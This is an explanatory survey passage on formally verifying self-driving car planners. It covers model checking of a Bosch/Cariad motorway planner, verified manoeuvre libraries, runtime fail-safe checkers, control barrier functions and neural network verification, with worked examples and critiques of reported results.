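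The planner builds a trajectory from a library of short manoeuvres. The example library has three (go straight, turn left and turn right), each lasting one second at about 20 metres per second. For each manoeuvre, a verified algorithm computes a reachable set that allows for small errors in the car's starting position, speed and direction. One manoeuvre may follow another only if its permitted starting states include every state in which the previous one can end. The planner searches for a sequence of up to ten manoeuvres that reaches the goal while staying clear of the road's edges and the obstacle.

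The researchers write this specification in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. They had to adapt it because a reachable set contains many possible positions. They require a set to have no overlap with anything the car must avoid, and to lie entirely inside a region the car must reach. If "not in the obstacle" meant only that the set does not lie entirely inside it, a set that half overlapped the obstacle would pass.

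They handle rounding in a similar way. The program replaces each number with a set that contains the exact value, and each calculation produces another such set. They had to prove that these sets contain the exact values for sine and cosine, which the vehicle model uses to turn speed and direction into position. They also proved that numbers convert correctly between Isabelle, which can store them with unlimited precision, and MATLAB, the software used to design the manoeuvres. Rounding can still make the planner reject a safe plan but cannot make it accept an unsafe one.

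Rizaldi and colleagues proved that the search always ends and that any plan it returns satisfies the specification. They demonstrated the planner on a two-lane road with one stationary obstacle, 16 metres long. The planner passed it by turning left, turning right, going straight, turning right and going straight. They call the example intentionally simple and use it only to show that the verified definitions can run as a program. It does not show how the method would handle traffic.

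### Searching an industrial planner for mistakes

A model checker works with states and transitions. A state gives every variable a value, including the position, speed and lane of each car and the planner's current decision. The simplest kind of checker starts from the permitted initial states and finds every state reachable in one transition, then in two, and so on. If the model is finite, the search eventually finds no new states. If none of the states found violates the constraint, the constraint holds for the whole model.

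König, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, applied model checking to a motorway planner that Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing. They checked an excerpt of more than 1,000 lines of C++ that decides whether to move to the faster lane. Their software automatically translated this code into input for nuXmv, a model checker that represents sets of states as logical formulas. This lets nuXmv handle models with infinitely many states, although the search may then never end.

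The planner is connected to a model of a straight, three-lane motorway that advances one second at a time. At each step, every other car chooses a whole-number acceleration between −8 and 6 metres per second squared, and may begin or abandon a lane change. The other drivers can behave much worse than real ones usually do, but the ego vehicle must always be able to avoid a collision by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 metres per second squared. The model also assumes perfect perception and control of the car. The constraint is that the ego vehicle never overlaps a car in front of it.

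nuXmv found two ways to violate it:

- **A hidden car brakes.** The planner tracked only the nearest car ahead in each lane. In the counterexample, that car speeds up and starts to leave the lane while another car further ahead brakes hard. The planner responds to the departing car, accelerates and hits the one that is braking.
- **Two cars enter the same lane.** The planner looked no further than the neighbouring lane. It decides to move from the right lane to the middle one, then waits two seconds before starting. Meanwhile a car from the left lane moves into the middle lane too, and they collide.

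The first case resembles the RSS example of a car that swerves and reveals a stationary vehicle, except that here the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash by braking in time. Tracking two or three cars ahead would not solve the problem, because they might all leave the lane and reveal a stationary vehicle. König and colleagues conclude that the planner needs a safety distance that allows for the worst case.

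They replayed both counterexamples in a simulator with the complete driving software, which confirmed that the defects were not artefacts of the model. They believe ordinary testing would also have found the defects, but with considerably more effort.

The running time depended on the number of other cars and the kind of search. A bounded search examines only a limited number of steps, so it can find a violation but cannot prove that none exists, whereas an unbounded search can do both.

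| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 minute or less | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 1 minute or less | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | about 2 minutes or less | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | about 2 minutes or less | 5.7 days |
| 5 | about 5 minutes or less | not reported |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | not reported |

These averages make the unbounded search look more dependable than it was. They leave out runs that the researchers had to abort, and the figure for three cars comes from two runs and the figure for four cars from one. Because the planner still violated the constraint, the times measure how long nuXmv took to find a defect. Proving that the planner has no defect could take longer.

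König and colleagues obtained such a proof for a simplified planner of about 100 lines, after correcting both defects. They say it is unclear what the proof means for the real system. The motorway model would have to include every danger on a real road, and they have not established that it does.

### From a verified model to running code

König and colleagues extract their model from the code. Most other projects start with a model, so someone still has to show that the program in the car behaves as the model does.

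Refinement closes part of this gap by adding detail in stages. In *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) model a car that has to pull over and stop at a given place. Their first model states only how the car's position and speed may change in each cycle. The second adds a switch between an unverified advanced controller and a simple baseline controller. The third specifies the baseline controller's manoeuvres, such as cruising for a certain time and then braking. At each stage they prove that the more detailed model allows nothing that the previous one forbids, so the safety properties still hold.

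The switching rule came out of an attempt to complete a proof. The advanced controller may stay in charge only if the car could still stop in time after two more cycles of full acceleration. Looking one cycle ahead is not enough, because the car may spend that cycle accelerating and must still be in a safe position when the next decision takes effect. Even the most detailed model is not a program, and it assumes that the surrounding cars drive at constant speed.

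Isabelle can generate an executable program from verified definitions, and Rizaldi and colleagues ran their planner this way. But they have to trust the code generator, and they assume that the car's hardware carries out the planned manoeuvres correctly.

A third approach leaves the planner unverified and derives a test for its decisions from the proved model. The ModelPlex tool does this for hybrid programs, and Fulton and Platzer describe two kinds of test. A controller monitor compares the variables before and after each decision. For a car approaching an obstacle, it permits acceleration only if enough stopping distance will remain, and it checks that the software has not altered values such as the measured speed. A model monitor also checks that the car then moved as the equations predict. ModelPlex proves that the model allows every behaviour that passes.

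The monitor is also software, so it could contain errors too. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) used another tool, VeriPhy, to translate both the monitor and an emergency braking routine into machine code. VeriPhy produces a chain of proofs from the hybrid program to the machine code. The proofs also cover the computer's arithmetic, and nobody has to trust an unverified compiler.

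Even then, the guarantee depends on sensors and actuators that work correctly. The theorem covers only following waypoints at permitted speeds, so a route through an obstacle would still cause a crash. The hybrid programs in these studies also all assume a new decision at least once every T seconds, and engineers must show separately that the processor can meet that deadline.

Bohrer and colleagues tested their monitor in AirSim, a driving simulator with more detailed physics than their model. Automatic controllers drove three courses, and the controller monitor rejected at most 4.7% of their decisions. The simulated car's motion departed from the model much more often, between about 4% and 66% of the time. There were no safety violations, but the full guarantee was absent about two-thirds of the time on the worst course, a fast one with long curves.

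### When the developers change the software

A proof about one version of a planner does not automatically apply to the next. Bohrer and colleagues consider it impractical to re-verify a controller after every change, because the proofs need human help. With a monitor, developers can replace the controller without redoing the proof, as long as the vehicle still fits the model. Selvaraj and colleagues get the same benefit by allowing any nominal controller. Their proof also still holds if the brakes change, provided someone enters the new braking value. A new type of manoeuvre would need a new model and proof.

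König and colleagues instead repeat the check on each version. Developers add comments to the code that link its variables to those in the motorway model, and the rest of the check is automatic. Developers with no experience of model checking could update these comments after typical changes. The team considered about two minutes acceptable for checking a proposed change, four hours for an overnight run, and five days or more before a release. By that standard, a bounded search for new mistakes with up to four other cars is fast enough to run on every change, but an attempt at a proof has to wait for a release.

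Small changes to the planner or the motorway model can make a run two or three times longer, and nobody can predict when a long run will finish. nuXmv also tends to return much the same counterexample until somebody corrects the defect. König and colleagues obtained two different counterexamples from the same version only because they banned the ego vehicle from changing lanes in one run.

### Why the proofs cover only part of a planner

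Model checking becomes harder with every additional road user. In the motorway model, each car has 15 possible accelerations every second, so four cars have 50,625 combinations. Over six seconds, there are more than 10²⁸ possible sequences, even without lane changes. nuXmv does not list them individually, but the unbounded search still took several days with four cars, compared with 30 seconds with one.

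It is unclear how many cars a check needs to include. Checks with more than two cars revealed no new defects in this planner, and the team's highest estimates were four or five for a straight three-lane motorway. Junctions and other road layouts would require a larger model. The planner code also contained no loops or recursion, either of which could make the search much slower.

Theorem proving avoids this growth by reasoning about all values at once, but it needs more human work. Fulton and Platzer explain that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every hybrid program whether it satisfies its constraint. A person therefore has to guide the proof. Finding the invariant is often the hardest part, and Selvaraj and colleagues found all of theirs by hand.

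Bohrer and colleagues needed 279 user interactions to prove their safety theorem and 589 to prove their liveness theorem, while KeYmaera X filled in about 54,000 and 226,000 steps respectively. The finished proofs ran automatically in 23 and 73 seconds, so most of the effort goes into finding a proof rather than checking it.

That work can recur with each driving situation. Kobayashi and colleagues reused their strategy for the stages of pulling over, but not their models, because each stage involves different cars and constraints. They also had to complete every proof by hand, since the automatic provers in their software worked poorly with the extension that adds real numbers. They expect links to external solvers to reduce this work.

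## Can every plan be checked while the car is driving?

To verify a planner before it drives, engineers have to cover every situation it might meet. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate that there are about 10⁸² situations for ten other road users on a five-lane road, with 20 possible values for each variable. Because the car is in only one of these situations at any moment, online verification leaves the proof until the car is driving and checks each planned trajectory just before the car executes it.

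A runtime checker, a separate module between the planner and the controller that steers and brakes, can check each plan while the car is driving. It receives the planned trajectory and a list of the detected road users, and passes on only motions that it has verified. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the approach in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Althoff, Pek and others at the Technical University of Munich then developed it into a method that aims for legal safety, meaning it should prevent every collision with people who follow the traffic rules.

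### Where everyone else could be

Planners usually work with the most likely future, for example that other cars will keep their present speed. The checker instead computes an occupancy set for each road user, which contains every point they could cover at a given time. It starts from the measured position and speed, allows for measurement errors, and computes the reachable set under limits on speed and acceleration. It then removes whatever the traffic rules forbid. Pek and his co-authors assume, for example, that drivers don't reverse and change only into lanes running in the same direction. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the checker drops that assumption for them alone, and their occupancy set grows.

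The computing time depends on the number of road users, and a busy junction can have more than 100. To deal with this, Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a crude model in which a road user can change speed and direction instantly, up to a top speed v_max. After t seconds, the road user could be anywhere within a circle of radius v_max·t. If the planned trajectory stays clear of the circle, the check is finished. Otherwise the checker adds a model with limited acceleration, then one that follows the lanes, and keeps only the points that all the models allow. Each model's set contains every position the road user can actually reach, so their overlap does too. After a short start-up phase, the computer can therefore stop at any time and still have a sound, though perhaps overcautious, answer.

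### The last moment to brake

Occupancy sets grow with time, so a long plan will often run into one of them. But the checker only has to determine how long the car can follow the plan and still have a safe way out. Pek and Althoff call this the time-to-react in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A pedestrian may enter the lane 20 metres ahead, and the planner proposes to carry on at the same speed. A full stop takes

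10²/(2·8) = 6.25 metres,

so the car can travel another 13.75 metres before it has to brake. At 10 metres per second, that takes 1.375 seconds. The checker approves the plan for 1.375 seconds and appends a full stop, which is the fail-safe trajectory. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond, as Pek and Althoff assume for their test car, the checker would approve only 1.075 seconds.

The car will not necessarily brake at the end of this time, because it gets new measurements after only half a second. If the pedestrian has turned away from the road by then, the checker may be able to approve a much longer part of the plan. If the pedestrian could still step out, the car has 0.875 seconds left before it has to brake.

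The approved part and the stop together last 2.625 seconds, and a pedestrian moving at 2 metres per second covers about 5 metres in that time. As with standstill safety, the prediction is usually too short for the occupancy sets to fill the road.

### Where a fail-safe trajectory may end

A trajectory could avoid every occupancy set for five seconds and still end so close behind a much slower car that a crash would soon follow. Every fail-safe trajectory must therefore end in an invariably safe set, which contains only states from which the car can avoid collisions forever.

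Let F(t) be the set of states in which the car does not overlap any occupancy set at time t. The invariably safe set S(t) consists of the states in F(t) from which the car can be steered to stay in F(t′) at every later time t′, so it contains no inevitable collision states. The time-to-react is the last time at which the intended trajectory is still in S(t).

Computing S(t) exactly would take too long, so Pek and Althoff use two conditions, either of which is enough to show that a state belongs to it:

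- **Safe distance.** The car can avoid the vehicle ahead by braking, even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop. The usual formula is the RSS one without any acceleration during the response time. A second formula covers the case that Koopman and colleagues found missing from RSS, in which the rear car has the better brakes.
- **Evasive distance.** The car can swerve into the next lane before it reaches the vehicle ahead. The swerve takes √(2w/a_lat) + δ seconds, where w is the sideways distance, a_lat the strongest sideways acceleration and δ the response time of the steering.

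Pek and Althoff limited their test car to braking at 4 metres per second squared and accelerating sideways at 8, with response times of 0.3 seconds. At 12.5 metres per second, it would need 23.3 metres to stop before a stationary obstacle but only 15.4 metres to swerve 3.5 metres to the side. The checker can therefore let the planner continue for longer if the next lane is free.

These conditions give an under-approximation of S(t). They may leave out some safe states, but they include no unsafe ones.

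The program that computes the fail-safe trajectory must be fast and predictable. It first tests whether braking alone is enough, and plans a swerve only if it isn't. It optimises the lengthwise and sideways motion separately, which gives convex problems that standard solvers handle efficiently. The safe distance grows with the square of the speed, but this kind of solver accepts only linear constraints. Pek and Althoff therefore replace the curve with straight segments that lie above it, which makes the required distance slightly longer. In complicated situations, separating the two motions can make the program miss a manoeuvre that exists, and the car then falls back on its previous plan.

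### From one plan to a whole journey

In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) proves by induction over planning cycles that the car can continue in this way indefinitely. The invariant is that the car always has a verified motion to follow that ends in an invariably safe state.

At the start, the car stands still in a safe place, and its fail-safe trajectory is to stay there. In every later cycle, the planner proposes a new trajectory while the car follows a verified one. Two things can happen:

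- The checker verifies the proposal in time. The car then executes the approved part, and the new fail-safe trajectory replaces the old one in memory.
- The checker doesn't verify it in time. The car continues with the motion it already has, including the old fail-safe trajectory if necessary.

Either way, the invariant holds for the next cycle, whether verification fails because the proposal is dangerous, the planner has crashed, or the checker's own computer has broken down. Pek stores the verified motion in redundant memory so that the car can still carry it out. If the checker later verifies a new proposal, the car returns to normal driving.

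The car may need the old fail-safe trajectory several cycles after the checker computed it. The trajectory is still safe then, because the original prediction already contained everything that other road users could legally do in the meantime. New measurements can only rule out some of those possibilities. Gruber and Althoff use the same fact to save time by reusing old occupancy sets.

This step fails if somebody breaks the rules. The checker then has to enlarge that person's occupancy set, which may now overlap the stored trajectory. The checker may find another safe trajectory, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

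### More than a collision check

A collision-free trajectory can still be dangerous. In *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles*, Stahl, Eicher and colleagues (2020) designed a runtime checker for an autonomous race car and listed what it would have to cover. A trajectory must start at the car's actual position, stay within the limits of the car's turning circle and engine power, follow the rules of the road or race, and require no more grip than the tyres have.

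Their condition for grip is

m·√(a_x² + (v²κ)²) ≤ F_max

where m is the car's mass, a_x its lengthwise acceleration, v its speed, κ the curvature of its path and F_max the greatest force that the tyres can transmit. Take a car in a bend with a radius of 50 metres, travelling at 20 metres per second. Turning alone requires 8 metres per second squared. If the tyres can provide 9 in total, only about 4 remain for braking. A checker that assumed full braking of 8 would approve a stop that the car cannot carry out.

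The emergency trajectory has to pass the same tests as the intended one. Stahl and colleagues build their list of tests by examining every connection between the car and its surroundings, but they note that this method cannot guarantee a complete list.

### A reckless planner on a test track

In August 2018, Pek and colleagues at BMW carried out 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series car on a closed test site near Munich. For some, they wrote a malicious planner that aimed for random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in its lane.

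In one run, the planner accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards the foam car. The checker approved the first seven seconds of the plan, after which the car braked and stopped directly in front of it. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and made an emergency stop, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, a pedestrian walked into the lane, and the car moved into the lane to its left. Verification took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in these three cases. Pek and Althoff report that the car remained safe in all 127 experiments.

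For safety, all the moving vehicles and pedestrians existed only in the car's software. The tests therefore show that a real car can follow its fail-safe trajectories, even in heavy rain, but they provide no evidence that real people stay inside their occupancy sets.

### The planner inside the checked system

Pek also tested a planner that ignored all other traffic, in simulations based on two recorded urban scenarios. At a junction, the checker stopped the car before it turned left, braking at up to 6 metres per second squared, and the car waited less than two seconds. In the other scenario, a pedestrian looking at his phone walked into the road. The checker had to intervene repeatedly, but the car avoided him. Its average speed was 6.36 metres per second, slightly higher than the 6.09 it reached with a planner that took other traffic into account.

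In the pedestrian scenario, however, the checker would normally have left the man's crossing out of the occupancy set, because Pek's definition of legal safety treats crossing the road in front of passing cars as illegal. Pek removed this rule for the pedestrian before the man stepped into the road. He suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions, but the proof doesn't cover whether that module would recognise an inattentive pedestrian in time.

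The third test used a planner that chose whether to stay in its lane or move left or right. Pek trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It drove in ten simulated motorway scenarios of just over eight minutes each, among about 50 other vehicles. It never crashed with the checker, but crashed in nine of the ten scenarios without it. The checker would make less difference to an ordinary learned planner, because Pek's could choose only safe actions during training and so had no need to learn to avoid collisions.

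In all these experiments, the guarantee applies to the planner and checker together, not to the planner alone. As with the monitor that Bohrer and colleagues used, developers can change the planner without a new proof and need to certify only the checker. Pek and colleagues report that prototypes of the checker's modules have only a few thousand lines of code.

The quality of the planner still matters, because a bad one repeatedly brings the car to the edge of the safe set, where there is no margin for error in the assumptions. Suppose the car in the pedestrian example does not brake until the last permitted moment, and can then brake at only 6 metres per second squared instead of 8. It reaches the pedestrian's path at 5 metres per second. If the planner had begun braking a second earlier, the car would have had another 10 metres and could have stopped easily. Pek and Althoff deliberately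 let the checker intervene as late as possible, because designers usually want a safety system to work that way. Any further caution has to come from the unverified planner.

### Checking commands instead of trajectories

Another kind of runtime checker uses a control barrier function. It corrects the planner's commands from moment to moment and doesn't compute a fail-safe trajectory. Engineers choose a function h of the car's state that is zero or positive in the states they count as safe and negative in all others. The checker permits a command only if

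dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

where dh/dt is how fast h changes under that command and γ is a positive constant. While h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the inequality holds throughout the drive, then h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), so a car that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

For a stationary obstacle at distance d, a suitable function is the distance that would remain after a full stop:

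h = d − v²/(2b)

Let u be the commanded acceleration, with negative values for braking. The distance shrinks at the speed v, and the speed changes at the rate u, so dh/dt = −v − v·u/b. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ b·(γ·h/v − 1)

The table applies this limit to the car from the pedestrian example, with b at 8 metres per second squared and γ at 1 per second. In every row, the car is still travelling at 10 metres per second.

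| Distance to the obstacle | h | What the checker permits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 13.75 m | acceleration of up to 3 m/s² |
| 16.25 m | 10 m | constant speed or braking |
| 11.25 m | 5 m | braking at 4 m/s² or more |
| 6.25 m | 0 m | full braking at 8 m/s² |

The fail-safe method would have let the car keep its speed until 6.25 metres, while the barrier function starts slowing it 10 metres earlier and more gently. A larger γ delays this intervention. Whenever the planner's command breaks the limit, the checker replaces it with the nearest permitted command.

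The proof assumes that the inequality holds at every instant, but a computer updates its commands at intervals. If the car accelerated at the permitted 3 metres per second squared for a whole second, it would then be 8.5 metres from the obstacle and need 10.6 metres to stop. The checker must therefore update its commands quickly and add a margin for the time between updates, much as Mitsch and colleagues did with their delay r.

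Sometimes no command satisfies the inequality. This can happen for several reasons:

- **The function ignores speed.** If engineers chose h = d, then dh/dt would be −v whatever the command. At 10 metres per second and 8 metres from the obstacle, the inequality would require −10 ≥ −8. No command could satisfy it, although the car could still stop in 6.25 metres.
- **The brakes are too weak.** When h reaches zero, the checker demands braking at 8 metres per second squared, which may be impossible on a wet road.
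- **Two constraints conflict.** One function may require braking at 4 or more because of the truck ahead, while another permits no more than 3 because of the van behind.

Choosing the function is therefore the hard part of the proof. A function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has at least one available command that satisfies the inequality. With several constraints, a single command must satisfy all of them. If other road users are moving, dh/dt also depends on what they do, so the proof must again assume limits on their behaviour. If a barrier-function checker finds no permitted command, it needs a separate emergency response, which the theorem doesn't cover, whereas the fail-safe method always has a stored plan to fall back on.

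### Does a checker have to forbid useful driving?

Stahl and colleagues point out that a car could never overtake if its trajectory had to avoid every manoeuvre that other vehicles might make. This suggests that any runtime checker must either forbid much of normal driving or let through actions that nobody has proved safe.

One of Pek's recorded scenarios shows how online verification avoids part of this dilemma. The planner proposes a move into the left lane, in front of a vehicle approaching from behind. That vehicle may legally accelerate to the speed limit, and the lane change would then end in a collision. The checker therefore cannot verify the complete manoeuvre, but it can verify the beginning, because the car could still swerve back into the right lane, where the vehicle behind has to keep its distance. By the next planning cycle, 0.6 seconds later, the gap is still large enough,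 and the car completes the lane change. It never performs an unverified action or has to use a fail-safe trajectory.

To find out how often a checker would interfere in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route between Munich and Unterschleißheim in March 2019, then ran the checker on the recordings. They had no automated planner for these roads, so they treated the driver's current steering, braking and acceleration, held constant for six seconds, as the intended trajectory. Predicting the other road users took 20.1 milliseconds on average, and planning the fail-safe trajectory took 16.1. The car updated its data on its surroundings only about every 200 milliseconds, so there was enough time for both steps.

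Pek and Althoff report the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks in 21 minutes, 101 (1.64%) failed. They examined each failure and judged 47 of them justified.

| Cause | Failed checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | yes |
| Prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | no |
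| Solver found no trajectory in a safe situation | 14 | no |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | no |

The low failure rate supports the paper's conclusion that the method isn't overly conservative, but more than half of the interventions were unnecessary. Counting the 18 cases of uncertainty as unnecessary too would raise the share to over 70%. However, the checker ran almost five times a second, so a single situation could produce several failures. All seven failures in the mapping row, for example, came from one vehicle that turned into a parking area. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and reduced the car's speed by 30%. That is comparable to ordinary braking, but a recording can't show how the drivers behind would have reacted.

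In a driving simulator, Pek asked 31 people to compare an adaptive cruise control system with and without the checker in five critical motorway scenarios. They felt significantly safer with the checker in four scenarios and rated it significantly more comfortable in three. But only the version with the checker received information about vehicles cutting in, which may explain some of the benefit. Althoff concludes in TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that simulations showed no loss of driving performance. The Munich recordings support the weaker claim that the losses were brief.

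Part of the dilemma remains, because a checker can permit more actions without letting unproved ones through only if it assumes more about other people. The largest group of unnecessary interventions occurred because the checker assumed that oncoming cars might turn left across the test car's path. Nobody had yet programmed the right-of-way rules. Adding them would remove these interventions, but the proof would then depend on oncoming drivers giving way.

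### Faster reachable sets

More detailed models of vehicle motion would make occupancy sets tighter, but they take longer to compute. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to do the calculation, using a million examples computed by a conventional program called NNV. Given the range of a vehicle's possible states and commands, the network estimates the range of states one step later. It took about 0.1 seconds per step, while NNV took more than 10.

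The network gains this speed by giving up soundness. In tests with a single vehicle, its set covered on average 98.6% of the area of possible positions computed by NNV after one step, and only 95.1% after five. The vehicle could be in the part that the network left out, and a checker might then approve a trajectory that leads to a collision. Fan and colleagues acknowledge a small probability of wrong results. The network and NNV gave the same safety result in all 100 random trials with one vehicle and all 100 with two. But 100 agreements are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 3%, which is far too high for a check that runs several times a second.

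The hundredfold speedup is also measured against a slow baseline. Five steps with the network take about half a second, whereas Pek and Althoff's complete check averaged 36 milliseconds on a car's computer several years earlier, though with a simpler model of vehicle motion. Gruber and Althoff's method saves time without losing soundness, because stopping early only makes the occupancy sets larger. A neural network can err in either direction, so adding a safety margin to its output would make it sound only if someone could prove that the network's error never exceeds the margin for any input.

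## What can be proved about a learned planner itself?

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about every input a network could receive, whether the network predicts other cars' movements or plans the ego vehicle's own. A proof about the planner itself would make the car rely less on late interventions by a runtime checker.

### Bounding what a network can output

Once training ends, a network's weights are fixed, so a verifier can treat the network as a long formula. In a common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies a function called ReLU, written max(0, x), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is active when its output is above zero.

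Suppose a tiny network calculates an acceleration from a single input z:

h₁ = max(0, z)

h₂ = max(0, 10 − z)

output = 0.1·(h₁ + h₂) m/s²

The input can be anywhere from −2 to 12, and the specification limits the acceleration to 1.5 metres per second squared.

The simplest method pushes the range of inputs through the layers. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 12, so the output lies between 0 and 2.4. This range contains every possible output, but it extends beyond 1.5, so it doesn't prove the limit. The true range is only 1.0 to 1.2. The computed range is wider because the method allows h₁ and h₂ to be 12 at the same time, although h₁ is 12 only when z is 12, and h₂ is 12 only when z is −2.

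The verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the problem according to which neurons are active:

| z | Active neurons | h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 0 | only h₂ | 10 − z | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| 0 to 10 | both | z + (10 − z) = 10 | 1.0 |
| 10 to 12 | only h₁ | z | 1.0 to 1.2 |

No input makes both neurons inactive at once, although each outputs exactly zero at the edge of its own range. The output stays below 1.5 in all three cases, which proves the limit. Splitting works because the network reduces to a linear formula in each case, and z cancels out in the middle case. Plain interval arithmetic would still give an upper bound of 2.0 there.

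A network with 100 neurons can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Verifiers therefore split only where their bounds are too loose, which is called branch and bound, and they start with tighter bounds than plain intervals. Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron's bent curve between two straight lines. In the example, h₁ is never more than (6/7)·(z + 2), and h₂ is never more than (6/7)·(12 − z). These bounds add up to 12 for every z, so the output cannot exceed 1.2 and the verifier doesn't need to split. In a deep network, however, the gaps between the lines and the curves accumulate from layer to layer, and splitting becomes necessary again.

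α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition for neural network verifiers, combines linear bounds with branch and bound (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got nothing for running out of time. The competition covers open-loop questions, which concern a single pass through a network.

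### Why a whole manoeuvre is harder

To show that a car avoids a crash, a closed-loop proof has to cover the whole manoeuvre, because each acceleration the planner outputs changes the car's position and speed, which affect the planner's next input. A proof that only limits one acceleration doesn't cover these later steps.

One way to do this is to draw a box around all the states the car could reach after one step, then use that box as the input to the next step. But the box contains every combination of position and speed within its ranges, and some of these cannot occur, because a car that has travelled further is often also moving faster. The interval calculation had the same problem when it combined two different values of z. The next step then starts from a box that is already too large, so the error compounds. If each step made the box 5% too wide, it would be about 130 times too wide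 after 100 steps.

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) shows this happening for a learned planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. The computed set grew without limit, though the actual trajectories did not. A verifier can reduce the growth by treating many steps as one long formula or by dividing the starting states into smaller boxes, but both take more computation. According to the paper, closed-loop verification works only for networks with up to a few hundred neurons.

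### Pixels and pedestrians

An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into steering commands or a trajectory. For a planner that receives a list of objects, "a pedestrian between 10 and 20 metres ahead" is a range of numbers, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. The network's internal values don't help either because, as Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) note in *Drive the Thoughts*, they don't correspond to the terms that driving specifications use, such as pedestrians, lanes and right of way.

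Researchers often prove a property that they can state precisely, for example that the planner's output stays within limits if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) objects that such proofs show little about how the planner behaves in real conditions, because a pixel limit large enough to include the same road at night also includes images that no camera could produce.

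They describe changes in visibility with a single number instead. In the CARLA simulator, they capture the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blend the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_cond − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The verifier bounds the steering for every value of s, so it has one unknown to deal with instead of thousands of pixels.

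Ghalan and colleagues trained four networks to steer a car at a constant 20 mph, two for a highway and two for an arterial road. On each road, one network learned from clear images alone and the other from all four conditions. The car has 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. A constant steering error Δδ moves it sideways by

v²·T²·Δδ/(2L)

after T seconds, where v is its speed and L the distance between its axles. Ghalan and colleagues use this formula to set the largest acceptable error at 0.84 degrees. Without any further driving, their bounds identified conditions in which a network trained only on clear images failed. They also found preliminary evidence of failures at intermediate strengths, which a test using only the original images would miss.

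The result does not prove that the car stays in its lane, because T comes from fitting the formula to simulated highway driving. T is about 1.85 seconds, and an error that lasted longer than that could push the car out of its lane. A half-strength blend of a clear and a foggy image may also look different from lighter fog. The team had to leave out rain because CARLA renders it with random variation.

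They compare one calculation, covering 133 positions along the arterial road, with the 10¹³³ combinations from testing ten strengths at each position. This comparison exaggerates how much computation the method saves. The 10¹³³ figure counts drives in which the strength changes independently from one position to the next, but the method bounds each image separately. Testing ten strengths at each position would take only 1,330 images, although the strengths in between would go untested.

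### A small controller in place of a large planner

Nath and colleagues avoid verifying the planner at all. They work with generative planners, which produce varied plans from inputs such as images or text and often have millions of parameters. Their method builds a library of verified plans:

1. The large planner proposes a path to the goal.
2. A small neural network, with no more than 100 neurons, controls the robot so that it follows the path. Its only inputs are the differences between the robot's current state and the next few points on the path.
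3. A verifier bounds the robot's motion over the whole path. The bounds cover every starting state in a given box and every disturbance up to a given size.
4. If the bounds avoid all obstacles and end inside the goal, the path goes into the library. Otherwise the method discards it.

At runtime, the large planner proposes a new path, and the robot follows the most similar verified path in the library. The robot therefore never follows an unverified path, though the planner influences which verified one it takes.

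Nath and colleagues simulated a quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) following 126 plans from a diffusion model, which creates a plan by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The quadcopter carried out 78.5% of the plans safely without feedback and 94.4% with the small controller. For a simulated wheeled robot, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Only 16% of 50 trials were safe, even with the small controller. The libraries of verified paths were 100% safe in both cases.

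That figure is 100% because the method discards every path it cannot verify, not because the planners improved. The certificate covers the stored paths and holds only if the robot starts in the right box, moves as the equations predict and meets no disturbances larger than those assumed. In some experiments, a neural network trained on simulated motion replaced those equations, so the theorem applies to the motion the network predicts.

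In one case, bounding the motion revealed a danger that random testing could easily have missed. Only seven of a million simulated flights ended in a collision, but the computed reachable set clearly overlapped the obstacle. The set is an over-approximation, so the overlap alone did not prove that a collision was possible, but the seven simulated collisions confirmed it.

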